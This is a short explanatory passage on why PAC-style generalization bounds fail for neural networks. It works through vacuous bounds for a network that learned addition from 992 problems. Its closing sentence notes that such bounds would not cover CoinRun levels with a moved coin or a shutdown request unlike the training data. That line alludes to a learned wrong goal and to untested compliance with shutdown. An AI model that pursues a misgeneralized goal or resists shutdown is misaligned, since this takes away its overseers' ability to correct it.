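$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

A bound above 1 is useless. For the network that learned addition from 992 problems, counting every possible function gives a bound of about 998,000. Counting the possible settings of a million 32-bit parameters instead gives about 22,000, which is still far too high.

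Even a tight bound of this kind would cover only new examples drawn from the same source as the training data, so it would not cover the CoinRun levels with a moved coin or a shutdown request in a situation unlike anything in training.
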